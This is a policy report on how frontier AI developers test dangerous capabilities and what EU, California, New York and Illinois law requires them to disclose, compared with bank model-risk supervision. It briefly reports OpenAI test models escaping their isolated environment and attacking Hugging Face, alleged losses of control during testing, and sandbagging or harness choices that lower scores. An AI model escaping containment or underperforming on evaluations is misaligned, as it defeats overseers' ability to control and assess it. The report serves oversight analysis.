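| 95% interval around the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Brinsa notes that the interval reflects only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. That choice matters because some of the models are unreleased. METR dated each of these from the day most Anthropic staff could use it, which let METR put them on the same timeline as public models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With public models alone, a reader could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Outsiders lacked the unreleased models, so they could repeat METR's calculation exactly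 and still reach a different conclusion.

Readers also cannot weigh most of the other evidence. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who serves as Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Cotra notes that they cover METR's reasons for believing that AI is the main cause of the current pace, and Mowshowitz notes that they cover the analysis of what might slow progress down. The second condition of the threshold and any forecast depend on these points.

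METR handled the redactions better than many reviewers could have. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who fully trusts METR's honesty could disagree with its interpretation if they saw the evidence. Mowshowitz prefers a redacted report to none, and suggests that Congress obtain the full one.

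The investigation also describes informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, in which staff voted with emoji. On average, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR considered this very loose evidence. Such votes are usually visible to everyone in the channel, so staff may have copied their colleagues.

A figure of 12 is not necessarily inconsistent with a doubling of overall progress, however. Cotra starts from a simple model in which research output depends equally on labour L and computing power for experiments C, so that

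output = √(L × C)

If C grows no faster than before, raising output by a factor g takes g² times as much labour. Capabilities also depend on computing power for training, whose growth has not accelerated, so Cotra estimates that researchers' discoveries would have to come 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. That requires 4 to 9 times as much labour, which Cotra raises to about 10 because each new discovery is harder than the last. The match with the staff's estimate is encouraging but proves little, since Cotra calls the result very uncertain and other assumptions could change it substantially.

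Anthropic's staff also disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, although they had all the internal evidence. One researcher told METR that the team used to skip ideas that took a day or two to implement and now tried many more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The results of a survey on that question could have varied widely depending on which 16 people Anthropic asked.

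### Making expert judgement checkable

Developers will keep needing expert judgement as their tests saturate, and much of what went wrong in the Opus 4.6 survey is easy to fix. A developer can choose the survey question and the rule for counting answers before anyone replies, then publish both with the first answers. To check for misunderstandings, it can follow up with everyone, or a random selection, instead of only those who gave unwelcome answers. Someone outside the company could run the survey and keep names confidential, so staff would have less reason to worry about what their managers hoped to hear.

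A survey can also have a bridging run, in which the developer asks the same people the same question about an older model whose abilities are now well understood. If they say the older model could replace a researcher when it plainly could not, or the reverse, readers learn how to interpret their view of the new one. A bridging run would also let readers tell whether the answers changed because of the model or because of the people surveyed, which is otherwise impossible when a company surveys different staff each time.

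Opinions become much easier to check when they are forecasts. Anthropic's question was about the next three months, so by May somebody could have compared the answers with what had happened. Forecasters often use the Brier score for this, which is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability someone gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the model did not reach the threshold, a person who had said 5% would score 0.0025 and one who had said 45% would score about 0.20. The survey gave both people the same answer to choose, so nobody could tell afterwards which of them had judged the model better.

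METR also recommended reporting measurements, such as trends in the efficiency of training methods and spending on research, alongside opinions. Measurements can be misleading too, as the two results for Model 2 suggest, but a reviewer can recalculate them. METR derived the figure of 1.97 from numbers in Anthropic's private report, but it could not recalculate the opinions of 16 people from a summary.

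Scoring forecasts of an event that has never happened is a poor test of judgement. Someone who always answers 1% will have an excellent record until the first model crosses the threshold, which is the case that matters most. Developers can partly avoid this problem by also asking for forecasts of smaller steps that should come sooner, such as whether a model will finish a named research project without help by a given date. Some of those forecasts would prove wrong early enough for the company or a regulator to learn whose judgement to trust.

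## What the law requires developers to disclose about their methods

As of December 2026, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 are the two laws in force that determine what developers of frontier models must disclose about their tests. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, and the US federal government relies on voluntary commitments. The EU can obtain far more detail about methods, but mostly in confidence, while California requires developers to publish only a summary of their assessments.

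### The EU AI Act

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to be in this category unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. A developer can therefore break the law by running a weak test, even if it fully discloses how the test was done. But the Act doesn't define the state of the art, so developers can dispute what it was when they ran the test.

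Developers must also keep technical documentation up to date. For these models, it must describe the evaluation strategies and results in detail, including the criteria and metrics. Developers don't have to publish the documentation, but they must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under the Act alone, a developer that changes its method must update the documentation but doesn't have to tell anyone about the change.

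The Commission can demand a developer's documentation, and any further information it needs to assess compliance, under Article 91. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating a systemic risk. For such an evaluation, it can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. Testing through the public interface would be limited by the same filters that hamper other outsiders, so the value of this power depends on how hard the Commission presses for better access.

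Developers face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if they intentionally or negligently break the rules, refuse access for an evaluation, or give incomplete or misleading answers to a request for documents. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but under the Act's timetable the Commission's enforcement powers began only a year later. For models already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

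### The Code of Practice

Developers can show they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The safety and security chapter is far more specific about methods than the Act is.

Signatories to the Code promise that their evaluations will be valid and reproducible. Reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, which covers re-running an evaluation but not replicating it. The Code relies on independent external evaluators for replication. Signatories must normally involve them, except when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found.

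Signatories also promise elicitation that is at least state of the art, reduces the risks of weak elicitation and sandbagging, and matches what realistic attackers could do. The Code sets no minimum number of attempts or tokens, so two signatories could reasonably disagree about whether the same test was thorough enough.

Before releasing a model, a signatory normally sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. For the evaluations that bear on systemic risk, it must include:

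- how the developer ran and scored them, and what tasks they contained
- how the developer elicited the model's abilities
- how the scores compare across model versions and evaluation settings, and with human baselines where these exist
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, with more on request

This covers much of what Reed and colleagues could not find in the public reports of 2025, including sample questions. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, unless national security law requires redactions. The public may see very little of it, because signatories have to publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

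The Code comes closest of these regimes to requiring developers to report changes of method. A signatory must update its report if it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety has been materially undermined, for example by a material improvement in the state of the art of evaluation. OpenAI's discovery that two harness settings nearly tripled a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 would plausibly qualify if the test concerned a dangerous ability. Each update comes with a log of what changed and why. A signatory must generally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

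Breaking the Code is not itself an offence, but a signatory that ignores it loses an easy way to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission can also take the signatory's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Because the first threshold depends only on computing power, a developer that built an equally capable model with less computing power than this would not have to make these disclosures. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

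A large developer must publish a framework describing how it handles ten topics, including setting and assessing thresholds and using outside evaluators. It chooses what to put in the framework but must then comply with it. It must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and this report can be part of the system card.

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.law, requires a developer to provide "summaries" of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and to state how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer doesn't have to name the harness, the checkpoint, the number of attempts or the token budget. The law encourages developers to match industry best practice in these disclosures but does not require it.

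If a developer materially modifies its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Changing a test counts as a material modification only if the framework commits to the old test. A developer that promises only "rigorous evaluation" can therefore replace every test without giving notice. Naming specific tests and budgets would expose it to legal risk, so developers have a reason to write vague frameworks.

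Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. For undisclosed changes of method, this ban matters more than the reporting duties, because a summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is accurate.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to manage risk while empowering government bodies to check their claims. The statute does more to trust companies than to empower those checks. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and, by default every three months, confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. But the law gives the office no express power to demand the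 tests behind those summaries. Developers must keep unredacted versions of published documents for five years, but this helps only if the missing detail was in the document before redaction.

Whistleblowers may be a better source. The law bars a developer from punishing employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General. An employee in such a role who ran a test under two harnesses and saw the company publish only the lower score could use this protection if they had reasonable cause to believe the company had broken the law. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so some outside testers would have to rely on other laws.

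Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. An earlier version set it at $10 million, according to the same Assembly analysis. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the EU maximum is $600 million, or 3% of revenue, while California's maximum for one violation is 0.005%.

### Complaints and enforcement in California

The first well-known complaint under SB 53 came within weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February and classified it as "High" for cyber capability, its first model to reach that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misaligned behavior that its own framework required at that level.

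OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called its framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this.

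Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the framework did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Even on OpenAI's reading, its compliance depended on a test result and staff opinions that outsiders could not check.

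If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI's good faith may not help much, because SB 53 exempts good-faith statements from its ban on misleading claims but does not exempt good-faith failures to follow a framework. If the safety report changed the framework's meaning instead of explaining it, OpenAI arguably also owed the public a revised framework and a justification within 30 days. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

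In July, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. The law's definitions help explain this, since most types of reportable incident involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and a developer owes a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily and asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

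In November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and how securely it isolated models during tests. The suit concerns the safety of testing, not the accuracy of scores, but the Unfair Competition Law could in principle also apply to a misleading claim in a system card.

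The case also shows how hard it can be to get records from an unwilling company. Bonta's office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was using a subpoena to investigate OpenAI. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

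No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) said that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major lab had identified, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so it would need to prove 400 violations by one defendant to match the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. It also wants court orders and any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost OpenAI much more.

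### New York and Illinois

New York nearly adopted a much stronger rule on methods. The RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure, and to keep those records while the model was in use and for five years afterward. Later amendments brought the act close to SB 53, which has no such requirement.

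The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened registration for large developers before the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. These developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and this oversight may matter more than the penalties if the office asks detailed questions about their tests.

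Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor who could compare test records from year to year could readily notice a change of method, but one who checked only whether the developer had followed its framework might miss the change, since the framework may not mention it.

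California has begun to regulate AI auditors, but SB 53 does not require frontier developers to hire them. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes two laws signed in September. SB 813 sets up a system for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), California is the third state with such a framework, after Connecticut and Virginia.

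The new laws will not quickly produce audits of dangerous-capability tests. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the register is due by 1 January 2029, and that a covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Since SB 53 requires little detail about test methods, an auditor could find a company compliant without learning how hard it had tested a model.

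### Voluntary federal commitments

Federal commitments on testing have been voluntary since July 2023, when leading developers promised the White House that they would test models internally and externally before release and publicly report the models' capabilities and limitations. Those promises set no standard for eliciting those capabilities or reporting changes in method.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company is to adopt internal controls and have an "independent external auditor" assess whether they work. A committee of the company's board will review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, the steps may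 eventually become law, but for now a company that broke its promise would face no legal penalty under the accord.

An auditor who checks internal controls might ask whether the company has a procedure for approving changes to its tests. That would be useful, but it would not involve re-running a test or judging whether the testers tried hard enough. The companies and the White House also disagreed about who should do such work. Shortly before the accord, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some officials and executives considered existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics pointed to METR's personal ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, while METR said it took no funding from frontier labs. Excluding everyone with such ties would remove many of the people who know how to run these tests.

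### If a developer changes its harness and says nothing

Suppose the developer in the earlier worked example switched to a harness that discards the new model's previous reasoning, so that the model scored 22% instead of 33% against a threshold of 30%. The system card reports the 22% score and describes the model as below the threshold, but does not mention the new harness.

| Regime | Is silence in the system card a breach in December 2026? | What could still be unlawful |
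|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Testing below the state of the art, or giving the AI Office incomplete documents |
| EU Code of Practice | No, if the confidential Model Report explains the harness | The Act's penalties apply, not separate ones |
| California's SB 53 | Not by itself | Calling the model "below the threshold", or breaking a promise in the framework |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | No, because neither is yet in effect | From 2027, probably much the same conduct as in California |
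| White House accord | No | Nothing under the accord itself |

In the EU, the test itself is the more serious problem. A harness that discards useful reasoning is hard to defend as state of the art when the developer has a better one, so the developer could be in breach even if it disclosed the change prominently in the system card. If it had signed the Code, it would also have to tell the AI Office how it elicited the model's abilities and how the scores compared across settings, and leaving out the 33% would break that commitment.

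In California the outcome depends on what the developer knew. If its staff had seen the 33%, the claim that the model was below the threshold looks materially misleading, and the company would struggle to defend it as reasonable. It might argue that the old harness was faulty. That defence would be good if the harness had let the model cheat, but poor if it had only given the model a better memory. The omission would also matter if the framework promised consistent methods or maximum elicitation. No court has yet ruled on how the ban applies to such a case.

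A developer can lawfully change its evaluation harness without telling the public, publish a score without its settings, and compare that score with an older one from a different test, provided the overall claim is not misleading. Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 requires developers to get approval before changing the harness, whereas bank supervisors require this of banks for some changes to risk models.

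If the developer had never run the new model with the old harness, it would have only the 22% result and could sincerely believe that the model is below the threshold. In California, it could plausibly rely on the good-faith exemption, although the Attorney General might reply that it was unreasonable not to check. A cautious lawyer might advise against a bridging run because it would produce evidence against the company. Developers have less reason to avoid the test in the EU, where the Commission can fine them for negligence and run the missing test itself.

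## How bank supervisors treat changed and failing risk models

Bank supervisors have relied on firms' own risk models for much longer than AI regulators have, and they have detailed rules for how a bank may change its methods, whereas AI laws mostly leave such changes to the developer. A bank must hold capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs its losses, and more of it for riskier assets. With its supervisor's permission, it can use its own models to calculate that risk. If a changed model produces a lower risk figure, the bank can hold less capital, so it has a financial interest in the result, as an AI developer does when it wants to release an AI model.

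### When a bank must ask before changing a model

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts changes to a bank's risk models by how much they matter. The bank needs permission for a material change, must give advance notice of some lesser changes, and can report the rest afterwards, at least once a year.

For credit risk, the numerical tests use risk-weighted exposures, in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one of the same size. If R is the total, the size of a change is

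(R under the old model − R under the new model) / R under the old model

Both totals must cover the same loans on the same date, so this calculation is a bridging run. For market risk, the risk of losing money when prices move, the bank calculates its risk figures with and without the change for up to 15 business days and takes the largest difference. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1311* (2025) sets new tests for a later generation of market-risk models.

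| Type of model | Change that needs approval | Change that needs advance notice |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | The whole bank's exposures fall by 1.5%, or those the model covers fall by 15% | Exposures the model covers fall by 5% (two months' notice) |
| Market risk, older rules | One risk figure moves by 1% on the first day, and then either one figure moves by 10% or the total by 5% | Listed types of change (two weeks) |
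| Market risk, 2025 rules | One risk figure moves by 1% on the first day, and then either the total falls by 10% or rises by 15%, or one figure falls by 15% or rises by 20% | All other changes (four weeks) |

Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted exposures, of which its mortgage model covers €10 billion. A new version of the model puts the same mortgages at €8.4 billion, a fall of 16% for the model and 1.6% for the bank. The change fails both tests and needs approval. If the new figure were €8.8 billion, the falls would be 12% and 1.2%, and the bank would only have to give two months' notice, during which the supervisor could challenge the classification.

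The credit tests count only changes that make the bank look safer. The 2025 market-risk tests count changes in both directions but allow larger rises than falls. This asymmetry is sensible because a bank that overestimates its risk wastes money, while one that underestimates it may fail.

Banks could avoid the tests by splitting a large change into small steps. If each step were judged separately, a bank could cut a model's figure by 6% three times in a row and only have to notify the supervisor, even though the total cut would be 17%. The regulation therefore forbids banks to split a material change, and it requires them to choose the stricter category when they are in doubt about how to classify a change.

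The percentages measure the size of a change's effect, so a well-founded correction that cuts a bank's exposures by 20% would score higher than an unjustified one that cuts them by 4%. Some types of change therefore need approval or notice whatever their size. A bank applying for approval must send its reasons, the technical documents, the report of an independent review, the measured effect and a record of the model's version numbers.

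The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that drafts technical rules for banks, reviewed ten years of experience with the credit rules. Its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) reports that the number of material changes needing approval had strained supervisors, left them less time to investigate their own concerns and delayed improvements to banks' models. Under the draft, fundamental changes, such as replacing a simple regression with a neural network, would always need approval. Most others would need it only if they failed the numerical tests.

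The draft also covers changes to how a bank checks its own models. A bank would have to give advance notice if it dropped a check without replacing it or lowered a pass mark, but it could report a stricter check afterwards. However, the EBA would let banks themselves define how large some effects, including changes in how a model ranks borrowers, must be to count as fundamental. A bank that set a high threshold could make some redesigns without approval.

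### Comparing estimates with losses

Banks commonly measure market risk with value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely over a given period. If a bank's one-day VaR at 99% confidence is $10 million, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in 100. In a backtest, the bank counts how often its losses exceeded the estimate. Each such day is called an exception. If the model is accurate, there should be about 2.5 exceptions over 250 trading days, roughly a year.

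The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, divides the results into three zones. Each result has a multiplier, which scales up the risk figure used to calculate the bank's capital.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber (formerly yellow) | 1.70 |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 |
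| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

Suppose a bank has seven exceptions. If its model is accurate and the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions is

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Adding up the probabilities for seven or more gives about 1.4%, so the model could be accurate, but probably isn't. The multiplier rises from 1.50 to 1.83. If the risk figure is $100 million, the capital requirement based on it rises from $150 million to $183 million.

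The zone boundaries are a compromise between flagging accurate models and missing poor ones. An accurate model has an 11% chance of leaving the green zone through bad luck, but only about one chance in 4,000 of reaching the red zone. If losses exceed a model's estimate on 3% of days, three times as often as they should, the model still has a 13% chance of staying in the green zone. SAMA's *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, the Saudi central bank's version of the guidance, encourages a bank in the amber zone to provide more information about its model before the supervisor acts.

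This graduated response lets a supervisor ask for more capital without first proving what went wrong. But the count doesn't reflect the size of each loss. A bank whose losses exceed its estimate on four days stays in the green zone, whether each excess is $1 or $1 billion.

### Giving several banks the same holdings

Two banks may report different risks because they own different assets or because their models measure risk differently. Supervisors can separate these explanations by having every bank assess the same hypothetical portfolio. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* includes one such exercise from January 2013, involving 15 internationally active banks.

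A second exercise, which included more complex holdings, broadly confirmed the first. The Basel Committee found that the banks' figures typically differed more for complex positions than for simple ones. It cautioned that imaginary portfolios show how much the figures could vary, not how much they do in practice, since a bank may own little of what its model handles badly.

Such an exercise lets the supervisor identify which models to examine first without waiting for a loss. It can't determine which bank is right. If 14 banks put the risk of a portfolio at about $10 million and one puts it at $25 million, the outlier may be the only one that noticed a danger. AI regulators could run a similar exercise by giving developers the same reference model to test.

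### JPMorgan's new model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. The value of these contracts depends on whether companies can repay their debts. Senator Carl Levin, whose subcommittee investigated the losses, described the office's use of risk models in a letter to bank regulators (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013).

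Javier Martin-Artajo, the unit's head of credit and equity trading, had asked for new VaR models in the summer of 2011 because he wanted lower results. In December he proposed cutting the unit's risk-weighted assets by about $7 billion through changes to models and by $2 billion through changes to its holdings.

In January 2012 the unit's VaR exceeded both its own limit and the bank-wide limit for four days in a row. Its staff hurried a new VaR model through approval instead of selling assets. The bank's internal reviewers accepted the model although they still had questions about how it worked and how the unit would run it. The new model cut the unit's reported VaR by 50% on its first day. The traders were back within their limits and kept buying. Between January and March, the face value of the portfolio grew from about $51 billion to $157 billion.

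The staff had some evidence that the old model was too cautious. Patrick Hagan, the analyst who built the new one, told investigators that losses should have exceeded the old model's estimate on at least 5 days in 100 but had not done so once in the previous year. At a rate of 5 in 100, losses would have exceeded it on about 12 days in a year of trading. But that record came from a smaller portfolio. Once the portfolio grew, the old model was much more accurate than its replacement. A backtest is a poor guide to a model's accuracy after the bank changes what it owns.

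Another model, the bank's Comprehensive Risk Measure, gave a clearer warning. It estimated the loss in a worst-case year with 99% confidence. At the end of February, it put the unit's possible loss at $6.3 billion, up more than 300% in about seven weeks. A senior risk manager in the unit dismissed the result as "garbage". Levin cites the figure as an accurate prediction because the unit lost nearly that much. The match was partly luck, since the model estimated an extreme loss and not the most likely one, but it correctly showed that the danger had risen sharply.

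In March Hagan proposed dividing the portfolio between two capital models in whatever way gave the lowest total capital requirement. Colleagues objected to Hagan putting this in an email, but the bank let the unit make the initial division on that basis. It did not let the unit reassign existing positions later. The unit could therefore lower its capital requirement without changing either model, by choosing which one to apply to each position.

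JPMorgan used the new VaR model for its public filings as well as its internal limits. On 10 May 2012, after billions of dollars in losses, it announced that it had returned to the old one, and the unit's VaR nearly doubled. The bank later admitted that it had implemented the new model poorly, with staff typing trading data into spreadsheets by hand. It said it had adopted the model to comply with updated capital rules and did not mention the aim of lowering VaR. In September it introduced a third model, which reduced VaR by about 20%.

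Regulators did not object when these changes appeared in the bank's public figures. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main supervisor, examined JPMorgan's VaR models in detail only after the losses. It found that the bank was using 40 VaR models that its own reviewers had rejected. It also found that the bank had for several years used the unit's VaR model for one set of capital rules without the required internal approval, because the developers had never supplied the documents the reviewers wanted. The reviewers had not told senior management.

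A fall of 50% far exceeds any of the EU's current thresholds for approval. But those thresholds apply to models that banks use to calculate capital, and JPMorgan calculated VaR at 99% confidence for that purpose and at 95% for its internal limits and public filings. The January change was to the 95% model, so a supervisor that controlled only the capital model could have missed it, even though the traders' limits depended on the 95% model. In a letter from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, Levin advised regulators to reconsider whether banks should keep separate models.

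### Rare catastrophes have no daily record

Banks can backtest their models because they see their gains and losses every trading day. AI developers have no such record for the catastrophes they assess, most of which are rare or have never happened. Suppose a developer says that its models have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. Even if the true chance were 1 in 20, there would still be a 60% chance of no catastrophe in ten independent years. To show with 95% confidence that the chance was below 1 in 1,000, a regulator would need nearly 3,000 years without one. The models and safeguards would also have to stay the same throughout, but developers replace theirs every few months.

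AI regulators also can't wait for several failures before concluding that a risk assessment was wrong, because each failure could be a catastrophe. A bank can survive ten bad trading days, and its supervisor can respond by asking it to hold more capital, but no reserve held by an AI developer could make up for a pandemic.

Banks face a milder version of this problem with extreme risks. JPMorgan's worst-case measure described a loss that the unit should exceed about once in a century, so nobody could have checked it with a year of results. Operational risk, which covers losses from events such as fraud and computer failures, is also hard to backtest because the largest losses are rare. EU rules once let banks use their own models for operational risk, subject to approval for material changes, but the EBA notes that the rules no longer allow this.

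## Which failings should end a regulator's reliance

An AI regulator can't make up for doubts about a developer's finding by requiring more capital, so it has to decide whether to accept the finding at all. If it rejected every assessment with a fault, it would have almost none left, so it needs a way to tell which faults justify rejection.

### The argument for conditional reliance

The argument has three premises:

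1. A regulator is justified in relying on a "below the threshold" finding only if the assessment would probably have come out differently had the risk been above the threshold.
2. Some failings break this link between the risk and the result.
3. A regulator that cannot tell whether the link holds should not rely on the result.

A regulator should therefore stop relying on an assessment when it finds such a failing or cannot rule one out.

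Probability makes the link more precise. Let p be the chance, before anyone reads the assessment, that the model is above the threshold. Let m be the chance that the assessment wrongly clears a model that is above it, and c the chance that it correctly clears one that is below. Once the developer reports "below the threshold", the chance that the model is really above it is

pm / (pm + (1 − p)c)

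Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before it is assessed, and 90% of safe models are found to be "below" the risk threshold. If a careful assessment misses 10% of dangerous models, a "below" finding cuts the chance of danger from 20% to about 3%. If a weak assessment misses 80% of them, the finding cuts it only to about 18%, so the regulator learns almost nothing.

Regulators often have good reason to accept a finding from a poor test, which a critic could raise against the first premise. A small, old model almost certainly can't design a weapon, however sloppy the testing. But the regulator is then relying on what it knows about small models, and would have reached the same view without the assessment. It knows much less about the most capable new models, so the quality of the assessment matters most for those.

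Most faults only weaken the link between a model's score and what it can do, so the second premise may divide faults too neatly into fatal and harmless ones. A harness that lowers a model's score by 10 points matters a great deal if the score is 8 points below the threshold and very little if it is 40 points below. This is a good reason for regulators to grade their responses instead of applying a single penalty. But some failings break the link completely. A developer that keeps adjusting its method until the score is low enough will report "below the threshold" whatever the model can do.

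The third premise is the most contentious, because it seems to treat a test that may be unsound as if it were unsound. Regulators can rarely confirm that a test was sound, so under it they would reject many good assessments. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 70% chance that the test was the careful one described above, and a 30% chance that it would have cleared any model. A "below" finding then leaves a 9% chance that the model is above the threshold, three times as high as if the regulator knew that the test was careful.

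Whether a 9% chance of danger is too high depends on how the harm from leaving a dangerous model without safeguards compares with the burden of the safeguards. If the harm to society would be 20 times the burden, the regulator should require safeguards whenever the chance of danger exceeds 5%. It would then accept a finding from a test it knew to be careful and reject the same finding from a test it could not check, even though the unchecked test was probably fine.

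Rejecting a finding on these grounds doesn't accuse the developer of anything, and the developer can often remove the doubt easily by handing over its records. Rejection is harder to justify when no developer could remove the doubt. For example, nobody can yet reliably show that a model isn't sandbagging. A regulator should respond to that kind of doubt by trusting every developer's findings a little less, rather than penalising one company.

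### Four questions to ask about a failing

**Could it reverse the conclusion?** This question follows from the second premise. To answer it, the regulator should compare the largest effect the failing could plausibly have had with the gap between the score and the threshold. A failing that could not have changed the conclusion needs only a correction.

A fault is a stronger reason to end reliance if it favors the developer. A fault that lowered the score weakens a finding that the model is below a risk threshold, while one that raised the score makes that finding more secure. If several faults all lowered the score, the regulator also has reason to suspect that the developer looked for errors only when it disliked the result.

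**Was the fault hidden from the regulator?** A regulator can allow for a fault it knows about. If it discovers one that the developer did not mention, it also has to wonder what else the developer left out.

A congressional investigation into a scandal over generic drugs began in 1988. By mid-1991, investigators had found that four employees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had taken illegal gratuities from drug companies and that eleven companies had falsified data. The FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991) describes the agency's response. Every company that had paid FDA staff had also submitted fraudulent data. In most instances where the agency found fraud or discrepancies in one of a company's applications, it later found them in others.

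Those companies were already under investigation, so we can't use the pattern to estimate how often AI developers hide things. But it is a reason to check a developer's other assessments after finding one hidden fault. The FDA also decided it didn't need to prove intent before questioning a company's data, since "Data may be unreliable due to sloppiness and inadvertent errors." The same reasoning applies to AI developers, because an accidental omission leaves the regulator as badly informed as a deliberate one.

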